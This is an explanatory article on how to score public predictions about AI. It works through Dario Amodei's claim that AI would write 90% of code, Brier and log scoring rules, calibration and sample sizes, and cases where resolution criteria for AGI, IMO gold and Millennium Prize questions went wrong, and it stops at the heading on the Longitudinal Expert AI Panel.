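# Scoring predictions about AI: resolution criteria, conditional forecasts and public track records

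## What makes a prediction about AI scorable, and how is the score worked out?

Forecasting means putting a probability on a future event and later checking it against what happened. A forecasting question is a question about the future with a fixed deadline and a stated way of deciding the answer. Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities, hosts many such questions, as do prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet money on the outcome. Once the answer is known, anyone can score a forecast by comparing its probability with the answer.

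Most public statements about AI do not have this form. An executive says that some capability is close, a critic says that progress has stalled, and a year later each can claim to have been right. The problem is older than AI. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to settle forecasts, describes pundits who predict more Chinese aggression this year and then grade themselves highly whatever happens. A question writer would instead ask whether anyone will die in a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea before the end of the year. Everyone can check the answer, but the question covers less than the original claim, since aggression can rise without a death. Forecasters call this step operationalising, which means replacing a vague claim with something they can observe or measure. Much of the disagreement over scored predictions is about whether the replacement was fair.

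### Turning one claim into a question

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and judge whether its design was secure. He gave no probability for either prediction, although earlier in the conversation he had put "maybe 70 or 80 percent" on a much broader forecast, that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within a few years.

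The claim has a number and a time limit, which makes it much easier to score than most. Commentators still disagreed about whether it came true, mainly because "the code" could mean several things.

The score for Amodei's prediction depends on whose code it covers. The Information, a technology news outlet, took it in September 2025 to mean all code. Its reporters asked Claude about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that made it into software in actual use. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, posted by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research a little over seven months after the interview, uses a more generous reading that covers Anthropic alone, and still finds the claim probably false. Fortune (2026) judged it largely true of Anthropic but not accurate for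 code overall, because AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code in most other businesses. Fortune also gave Amodei's window as six to nine months, which is a good reason to copy a prediction's wording from a transcript.

Even for Anthropic alone, the share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Programmers "merge" code when they add it to a shared codebase that colleagues use or that the company may deploy. As Redwood Research understands it, AI wrote something like half of the merged lines across Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If the count includes all useful code, even scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though it is hard to measure.

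| What counts as "the code" | Estimate, autumn 2025 | Whose estimate | Had it reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | about 40% | Claude, in The Information | No |
| Code that reaches production, everywhere | 20–25% | Claude, in The Information | No |
| Merged lines, all of Anthropic | about 50% | Redwood Research | No |
| Merged lines, some Anthropic teams | about 90% | Redwood Research | Yes |
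| All useful code at Anthropic | nearer 90% than 50% | Redwood Research | Unclear |

In an online thread on the claim, *Dario Amodei*, one grader marked it "False in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure, since anyone can write a short script that generates a great many of them. Another participant answered that lines are a poor measure of productivity but a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, and probably what Amodei meant. Lines seem to be the right measure for scoring this sentence, but the grader is right that they don't measure what most people want to know. The Redwood Research author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code that nobody would otherwise have written.

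The question also needs a resolution source, which is the dataset, document or person that settles the answer. Amodei would be a poor one. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that includes both a Yes and a No. He later told the businessman Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff pressed him. Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to publish a figure and explain how it had counted, in something like a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model.

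Measurements by outside researchers have limits too. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier trained to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones, and put the AI share in the United States at over 30% by the end of 2024. That estimate covers only one programming language on the code-sharing site GitHub, and excludes companies' private code. The result can also depend more on the method than on how much AI is actually used. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. Counting only the agents' official bot accounts would have undercounted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by a factor of 30. "According to a study of public repositories" is therefore too loose for resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer.

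A careful writer sets more than one date. The prediction was made in March 2025, and it seems fairer to the speaker to use the later end of his range, six months, which makes September 2025 the month to measure. Forecasts should close before September begins, and the answer has to be looked up after it ends, when a figure for the whole month can exist.

Finally, the source may publish nothing. The writer could count that as No, but then forecasters are partly predicting what Anthropic chooses to publish. *Systematizing Epistemics* gives a similar example, in which a question meant to be about the number of COVID-19 infections can turn into one about how fast a country rolls out tests. Its author prefers "the best published estimate" to "the number published by source X", because sources disappear and better ones turn up. With that wording, somebody has to judge which estimate is best, and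 the writer should name that person in advance.

If all else fails there is annulment: the question closes without an answer, and no forecast on it counts. This is not a freak event. In Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a human expert checked 100 machine-written questions and found that three needed annulling. In every case the data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted collection for one question, and for two the permitted sources did not publish what the question required. The paper's estimate for its own questions is about 4%, against a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. (Annulment also has a planned use, in forecasts that apply only if some condition comes about.)

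Put together, a workable version might run as follows:

> Will AI systems write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into its production codebase in September 2025? Forecasts close on 31 August 2025. The answer comes from any official company-wide figure that Anthropic publishes by 31 December 2025. If there is none, a named judge uses the best published estimate available on that date. If the judge finds no usable estimate, they annul the question.

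With the judge's clause, this question would probably have resolved No, based on Redwood Research's figure of about half. Without the clause, it might well have been annulled. Neither result is very satisfying, since Redwood Research's figure relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

The deadline matters as much as the wording. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in an updated prospectus for its stock market listing, put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at more than 90%. The same question with a deadline one year later therefore resolves Yes, assuming "contributions" and merged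 lines are roughly the same. The broad reading was still false then. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, gives 47% as the share across developers. That figure is uncertain because it is a second-hand report of a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, but it is well below 90%.

### The Brier score and the log score

A resolved question can't be scored without a stated probability. Amodei didn't give one, so Redwood Research estimated it. If "three to six months" means that his median guess was about four and a half months, he implied around a 65% chance of it happening within six. This is an outsider's estimate, but it is enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

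Write *p* for the probability that the forecaster gave to Yes, and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened:

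Log score = ln(*p*) if Yes, ln(1 − *p*) if No

In this form the score is never above zero, and higher is better. Some writers flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty, so it helps to check which convention a table uses.

| Probability given to Yes | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Log if Yes | Log if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
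| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

On the merged-lines reading, Amodei's reconstructed forecast of 65% scores 0.42 on Brier and −1.05 on log, both worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Redwood Research's author, who had expected a No, estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. A forecaster is one bit ahead of another after giving twice as much probability to what happened, such as 70% on No against Amodei's implied 35%.

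The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster can lose at most 1 point on a single Brier-scored question, so someone who says 99.9% and is wrong does barely worse than someone who says 99% and is wrong. On the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% lowers the score by 2.3 points if the forecast is wrong, from −4.6 to −6.9, and raises it by only 0.009 if the forecast is right, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. A commentator who says something will "never" happen, a forecast of 0%, loses 1 point under Brier if it does happen, but scores minus infinity on the log score. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

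Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Statisticians call such rules proper, and it is easy to invent one that is not. If the score were the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, for example, it would reward exaggeration. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72. One who says 5% averages 0.80, and 0% would do better still.

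The Brier score closes that loophole. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*. Their expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term depends only on the event. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so a forecast above or below *q* adds the square of the difference to the expected penalty. For the log score, the expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = *q*. In the die example, the 17% forecast averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated forecast and −0.51 for one hedged up to 30%.

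Keeping a score proper is harder when people can change their forecasts over time, especially for AI milestones. "Will a model do X before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. A forecaster could exploit this by saying 99% at the start, hoping for a quick Yes, and dropping to a low number later. To prevent this, Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole planned life of the question and counts the days after an early resolution as zeros. In its example, a worker has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Without the zeros, honest forecasting averages 36 points and the exploit averages 68. With them, honest forecasting averages 56 and the exploit 48. The zeros also mean that people who correctly foresaw an early breakthrough get oddly small scores for it.

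### Calibration, baselines and other forecasters

A Brier score of 0.20 means little by itself. One thing to check is calibration, or whether events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is necessary for trust but surprisingly easy to achieve. Of the 1,499 questions in the Bosse and colleagues study, 29% resolved Yes, close to the usual rate on Metaculus. Someone who knew only that rate could answer 29% to every question and be perfectly calibrated without giving any information about a particular event. Their Brier score would be 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21. They would lack what the paper calls refinement, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. The Brier score measures both calibration and refinement, which is how Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reach a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.134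 on the same questions.

The lazy 29% forecaster is an example of a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat. The plainest baseline is 50% on everything, worth 0.25 on Brier. Metaculus builds its Baseline score on this one, rescaling the log score so that 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability given to the outcome) + 1)

An 80% forecast scores +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. Someone who believes the probability is 80% therefore expects to score +28 by saying so, but only +21 by claiming 90%. A 50% baseline is usually too easy to beat on AI questions, because so many resolve No. A better baseline might be the historical rate for similar questions or a straight continuation of the existing trend.

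The other way to judge a forecaster's score is to compare it with other people's. Metaculus's Peer score takes the forecaster's log score, subtracts the average log score of everybody else on the same question, and multiplies the result by 100. Suppose three people give 90%, 60% and 30% to something that happens. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.51 and −1.20, and their Peer scores are about +75, +14 and −90. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, apart from rounding. When an event was easy to foresee, everybody has a good log score and nobody gains much. A forecaster who gave 10% to a surprising event when the rest gave it 2% does very well, despite having thought it unlikely.

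### Why counting hits misleads

Newspapers and admirers usually grade pundits more simply, by counting how many predictions came true. Since 70% of the questions resolve No, a commentator who answers No to all of them will be right about 70% of the time without knowing anything about the subject. An AI sceptic can build a good record this way if somebody else picks the questions. An enthusiast can do the same by predicting that next year's models will beat this year's.

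The difficulty of the questions affects forecasters' scores even when they use probabilities. Imagine two people who both know the true chance of everything they are asked about. One takes questions where the chance is 95% and the other takes questions where it is 60%. The first will be right 95% of the time and average a Brier score of 0.0475, while the second, who is equally skilled, will be right 60% of the time and average 0.24. A proper scoring rule gives both of them a reason to report the probabilities they believe, but their scores are comparable only on questions they both answered.

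Predictions without probabilities are harder to score, because the grader has to invent the missing number. For example, Amodei said that in twelve months we "may" be in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code. Redwood Research points out that people often misquote this as something he expected. If it doesn't happen, his Brier penalty is 0.04 if "may" means 20%, but 0.64 if it means 80%. A hit rate is cruder still, because the grader must either treat "may" as a certainty or leave the remark out.

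### How many questions a verdict needs

If two forecasters give probabilities for the same questions and one has a better average score, how good is the evidence that this forecaster is more skilled? Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and Ann always says 70% while Ben always says 60%.

When an event happens, Ann scores 0.09 and Ben 0.16, so she gains 0.07 on him. When it does not, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.36, and she loses 0.13. Her average advantage is

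0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

per question. The swing between a good result and a bad one is 0.20, which makes the standard deviation 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The noise on a single question is nine times the size of the signal.

Averaging over *n* independent questions reduces the noise to 0.092/√*n*, the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to treat a gap as real only if it is at least two standard errors. Setting 0.01 = 2 × 0.092/√*n* gives *n* ≈ 336. Even with 336 questions, Ann's measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time by chance. A judge would need about twice as many questions for an 80% chance of detecting her advantage.

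With 50 questions, luck can easily decide the contest. Ann finishes ahead only if more than 65% of the events happen, and Ben wins about 22% of the time. Larger differences in skill take far fewer questions to detect. If Ben said 50% instead of 60%, the number of questions needed would fall from 336 to 84, because doubling the gap between his forecast and Ann's divides that number by four.

Simulations that don't assume identical questions give similar results. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compares a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with rivals whose forecasts contain random noise. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. A rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question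 tournaments.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are correlated. If a laboratory releases an unusually strong model in November, questions about a coding benchmark, a mathematics test and the length of task that an AI agent can finish may all resolve to Yes in the same week. A forecaster who expected fast progress then scores well on all of them for being right about one thing. Suppose that such questions come in groups of ten, and that the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which raises it from 336 to about 1,850, more checkable predictions than most commentators on AI will make in a lifetime.

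Metaculus had the same problem when it compared AI forecasting bots with professional human forecasters. Its example was a set of 15 questions about which countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox, which clearly carry less information than 15 unrelated questions but more than a single question. Metaculus gives linked questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* logically related questions counts for log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so three questions about different thresholds for the same quantity count as one and a half. Its staff admit that the weights are partly a matter of judgement, but using them is surely better than treating the questions as independent.

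The rankings in that tournament were still unstable. Reweighting moved one bot from 18th place to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Another ranked 40th among the bots but first in the direct comparison with the professionals, partly because of a single question about a music award. The bot gave 1% to an outcome that then happened, and it lost 383 points in the bot ranking but none in the comparison, because the professionals had not forecast on that question. Metaculus attributed such differences to noise. It advises anyone comparing track records to choose the scoring method before collecting any data, because afterwards they can usually find one that favours their preferred winner.

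## Why do questions about AI milestones so often resolve badly?

Amodei's prediction contained a percentage, but predictions about AI milestones often contain only a phrase, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Whoever turns the phrase into a forecasting question has to supply the criteria for resolving it. The most quoted attempt is the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on which about 1,800 people have forecast the date when somebody will first announce a "weakly general" AI. (Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site.)

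### The question on weakly general AI

To count, a single piece of software has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy:

- It must "reliably pass a Turing test" of the sort that would have earned the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. In a Turing test a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
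- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous sentences. The question offers the Winogrande dataset as an example, and allows any comparable set on which people score above 90%.
- It must match the 75th percentile of human candidates, a score of 600 in 2016, on the full maths section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
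- It must learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game.

Each condition made sense in 2020. An open conversation lets the judge probe for any weakness. Winograd sentences require common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader can't tell from grammar alone whether "it" is the trophy. The set had to be "robust" because word associations gave the answers away in some older sets. Exam pages contain diagrams as well as text, and the cap on training exams guards against memorised answers. Montezuma's Revenge gives the player almost no reward until a long run of correct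 moves is complete, and DeepMind's 2015 game-playing program, which beat people at many Atari games, scored zero on it. The requirement for a single system stops an entrant from combining four specialised programs and calling the result general.

The Loebner Prize was already in decline when the question opened. According to Wikipedia's *Loebner Prize*, the 2019 contest had no panel of judges and no human competitors, and the prize was reported defunct as of 2020. Forecasters therefore have to imagine a contest in the old format. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, an essay by a sceptical forecaster, reconstructs the rules from archived pages about the 2018 final. Four judges, four bots and four humans took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes, and a bot needed to fool half of the judges to win silver.

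As the essay points out, even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges can do no better than chance, the bot has a 31% chance of fooling fewer than two of them and missing the medal. It is unclear what passing such a test "reliably" would mean. A bot can also fail by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze medal in 2018, observed that giving the exact population of Norway is not very humanlike. When the essay appeared, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024. The essay called this hard to imagine, and no system met them by then.

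By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought that only the video game test was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) gives his tally: GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the maths test. But the question requires a single system that can pass every test, and Mollick counted three different models. His tally is also generous on individual tests. GPT-3 came close to 90% on the original Winograd sentences, but OpenAI's published score for it on Winogrande was about 78%. A model trained on much of the public internet has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams, though outsiders can't check. If a judge strictly applied the question's limit on exams in the training data, it could disqualify nearly every strong model.

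Today's models may still have the abilities in question. The best of them could very probably get through Montezuma's Revenge with a little help from engineers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). But AI companies have little to gain from a certified run through a 1984 Atari game. Even if somebody organised one, the judge would have to decide whether a model trained on walkthroughs had "learned" the game within 100 hours.

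The question was still open in the second half of 2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. In early 2020 the median was around 2050. By the time The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* appeared, it had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It then moved later, to 17 October 2027 in October 2025 and, according to a copy of the site from June 2026, to 23 June 2028. Models improved enormously over those last eight months, yet the expected date slipped by eight months. The most likely explanation is that forecasters had stopped predicting AI progress and were predicting when somebody would settle the remaining clauses.

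Readers who see only the headline number would not know this. The Decoder's headline changed "weakly general" to "human-like", although a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down a job. The date of weak AGI also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28.1. If an Atari game delays the start of that interval by two years, the interval shrinks by two years even if superintelligence arrives on the same date.

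### The stricter question on general AI

Metaculus also has a question about the first "general" AI, without the "weakly", and its tests are much harder. The Turing test lasts two hours, uses more than text, and is adversarial, meaning that the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, according to Longterm Wiki. It needs at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many academic subjects. It also needs 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a single attempt at each.

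Its author evidently planned for the possibility that nobody would run the tests. A copy of the rules on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions anyone can write, gives three ways to reach an answer. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it could meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the public first heard about the system and its capabilities, even if the committee votes much later.

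Forecasts on the strict question have behaved more like forecasts about AI. Between copies of the site from October 2025 and the second half of 2026, its median moved from June 2033 to 8 November 2030, while the weak question's median moved by only six weeks. Part of the difference may be that the strict question has other ways to resolve, so forecasters can expect an answer even if nobody ever buys the model car.

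Some people think the strict question is too demanding, and others think it is too easy. The robotics requirement makes it too demanding for those who care mainly about office work or research, because software that could replace every programmer and economist would still fail if it couldn't operate a robot. The creator of Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a system might qualify even if it couldn't develop new capabilities for itself. The market had only seven traders, who put the chance that the question would turn out too weak in this sense at 76%. Both objections could be correct, because the tests require a skill that many people don't care about and leave out learning on the job, which may matter more.

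### How resolution criteria fail

A prediction can meet its literal criteria without answering the question readers cared about. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would take first place on a major leaderboard. Lee (2026) recounts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report marked this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in a ranking for web development. Many readers would have wanted to know whether a Chinese model held a lasting lead across all evaluations, and Kimi K3 did not. Turing tests can have the same problem. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* cited an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above chance. The conversations lasted five minutes, and another user pointed out that the market's criteria required at least two hours.

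Some questions resolve badly because the source meant to settle them no longer exists. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened in September 2021, after the prize had stopped running. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031 and only a 0.5% chance to a date after 2100, although "never" was by then the obvious answer. Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. A single sentence about what to do if the contest ended would have prevented this.

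A question with several conditions can't resolve Yes until the last one is met. In the weak-AGI question, that is the video game condition, if Mollick's tally is right. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". Adding conditions also makes it less likely that all of them will be met in time. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests in time, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Results on real tests of ability are correlated, which makes passing all of them more likely than this calculation suggests, but whether anyone runs a particular test has little to do with how capable the system is.

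Question writers also forget to say how much effort, money or human help is allowed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $26,000. That run used the organisers' standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. With a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, the score was 99.9%. The question "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" therefore resolves No or Yes depending on the harness. Before September, few people would have guessed that the harness would matter more than the choice of model.

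### A gold medal with several verdicts

In other cases AI reaches the milestone but the official test never takes place. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary school students with six problems worth seven points each. Willison, a programmer who follows AI closely, reported that in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Each scored 35 out of 42, which was enough for gold.

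A Polymarket market with about $1 million in trades was to resolve Yes "if any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025, according to the rules copied in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. The resolution depended on whether either of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), "demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize". Both are competitions with their own rules, which require a system to be open to the public. The models from OpenAI and Google were private, so a question that seemed to be about mathematical ability came to depend on whether the software was open. In the last recorded trades, a share that would pay $1 on Yes cost a tenth of a cent.

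Other graders looked at the same event and reached different verdicts:

| Grader | What had to happen | Verdict for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | An AI reaches the gold-medal standard | Hit |
| Manifold | An AI that some outsiders can already run reaches it | No |
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO declares a winner | Traders near certain of No |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, relied on Google's score. Manifold's market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on 29 July, and it is the best written of the three. Its creator explained that the purpose was to find out whether members of the public could produce gold-medal solutions once the problems were online. To match that purpose, a model counted as "publicly accessible" only if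 the public knew about it and there was credible evidence that some people outside the laboratory had been able to run it. The No was not a technicality, because the question was about access.

The Polymarket rules are harder to defend. Their first sentence alone would have led a trader to expect Yes to win, but the full rules pointed to No. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar weakness, because it took its answer from the IMO Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds AIMO. Polymarket still reused its own wording for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* records trades at 82 cents for Yes in this much smaller market. Those traders must have expected either one of the two competitions to declare a winner or the same words to be read more generously.

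A clearer question could have been written before the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required a gold-level score under the same time limits as the human contestants, and accepted proofs in ordinary mathematical language or in a formal language that a computer can check. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month. The July announcements fit those terms well, but the word "reliable" is the weak point. According to a post in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the organisers had asked companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, and OpenAI announced its score before the ceremony. OpenAI had not joined the companies that cooperated with the IMO on testing their models, so the poster doubted that its medal was legitimate. Because Google achieved the same score, no grader had to decide whether OpenAI's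 result counted. If OpenAI had been the only company with that score, the rules would have needed a sentence on whether a company may mark its own model's proofs.

### When has AI helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same group of specialists, asked whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median probability was 60% by 2040. The prize problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. One is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof of it, found with the help of AI, appeared in November 2026.

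The date is November 2026 if "solved" means that a correct proof exists, but it will be years later if it means that the Clay Institute has awarded the prize. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the seven prize problems, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. A question with a deadline at the end of 2027 would therefore resolve Yes under the first definition and No under the second. The panel's 2040 deadline makes this ambiguity much less important, because even a slow institution has time to act.

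The choice of judge matters less in mathematics than in most fields. Once a proof checker such as Lean has accepted a formal version of a proof, people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. It still helps to decide in advance what else would count as solving the problem. A counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would settle the matter as firmly as a proof, but some people might hesitate to call that "solving" it. People would argue for much longer about whether a proof of an important special case counts.

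"Substantially assist" is the difficult part. An AI can search the literature, check a calculation, fill in routine steps, translate a finished proof into Lean, suggest the decisive idea or write the whole argument. Most people would say that the last two are substantial and the first two are not, but the middle two are a matter of taste. Nobody can test whether the proof would exist without AI. Asking the people involved is more practical, though an AI company has a reason to emphasise the machine's share and a mathematician may have a reason to play it down. A careful question writer would name the document to consult, such as the paper's own account of who did what, and say which contributions are enough.

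The difficulty may have little practical effect on this question, because the Riemann hypothesis was not the only candidate. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it, but independent experts still had to examine it at the time. If the proof holds up, it counts as "solve" rather than "assist", and a grader who was unsure how much AI helped with Riemann could answer Yes based on Navier–Stokes alone. A Yes would give the panel's median forecast of 60% a Brier score of 0.16. The result would not help resolve a question about whether Astra in particular is a general intelligence, however, because a different model found the proof.

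The requirement for AI assistance would also have become weaker over time. By the late 2030s mathematicians may use AI for almost everything they write, and a generous judge could then find substantial assistance in any proof. The question would be equivalent to "Will anyone solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040?"

### Certainty against relevance

A question writer could remove the doubt by asking whether the Clay Institute will award a prize by 2040 for a proof whose published version credits an AI with the main idea. Two strangers would nearly always agree on the answer. But the answer would also depend on two things few people wanted to know about: how quickly the institute works and how authors like to share credit.

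Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The question resolved No, which tells us more about OpenAI's publicity than about GPT-5. Even a question about what a company claims can be hard to resolve. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test. Anyone resolving a similar question about GPT-6 Astra would have to decide whether Brockman's personal opinion counted as a claim by OpenAI.

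Leaving out the criteria is worse. The *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027", which Lee classes as the only one of the nine that nobody can score. A year from now, one reader will say that AGI is already here and another that it is a long way off, and the report gives them no way to settle it. LEAP defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Its experts' median date was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. Huang's date was September 2026, and most of the 24-year gap probably comes from different definitions of AGI.

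Lee allows that the vague version has some merit, since the date depends largely on which definition a writer picks. This is a fair warning about definitions, but it doesn't justify a prediction that can never be wrong. A better response is to ask several narrow questions with different flaws, such as one about a benchmark, one about office work and one about robots, and to report each date under its own name instead of calling them all AGI. The other option is to keep the broad question that people care about and let named judges answer it when the time comes. One trader on the weak-AGI market refused to bet on those terms because the answer would depend on agreement among "industry experts", who, the trader wrote, "are biased".

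## Can a panel of people decide the answer?

For some questions, the only judges are experts who may be biased. No statistical agency will publish a figure for "rapid AI progress", and no single benchmark would capture it. A question writer can still get an answer by choosing a group of people and a date, and asking forecasters to predict what the group will say on that date. This is panel resolution, also called intersubjective resolution.

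The case for using a panel is mostly practical. Once the panel has answered, the organisers can score everybody's forecasts and pay for accuracy, which they couldn't do if the question stayed open indefinitely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people forecast more accurately when a proper scoring rule determined their reward. A panel also lets question writers ask about "rapid progress" without reducing it to a test score that few policymakers care about. The drawback is that every forecast then mixes a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will judge it.

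### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

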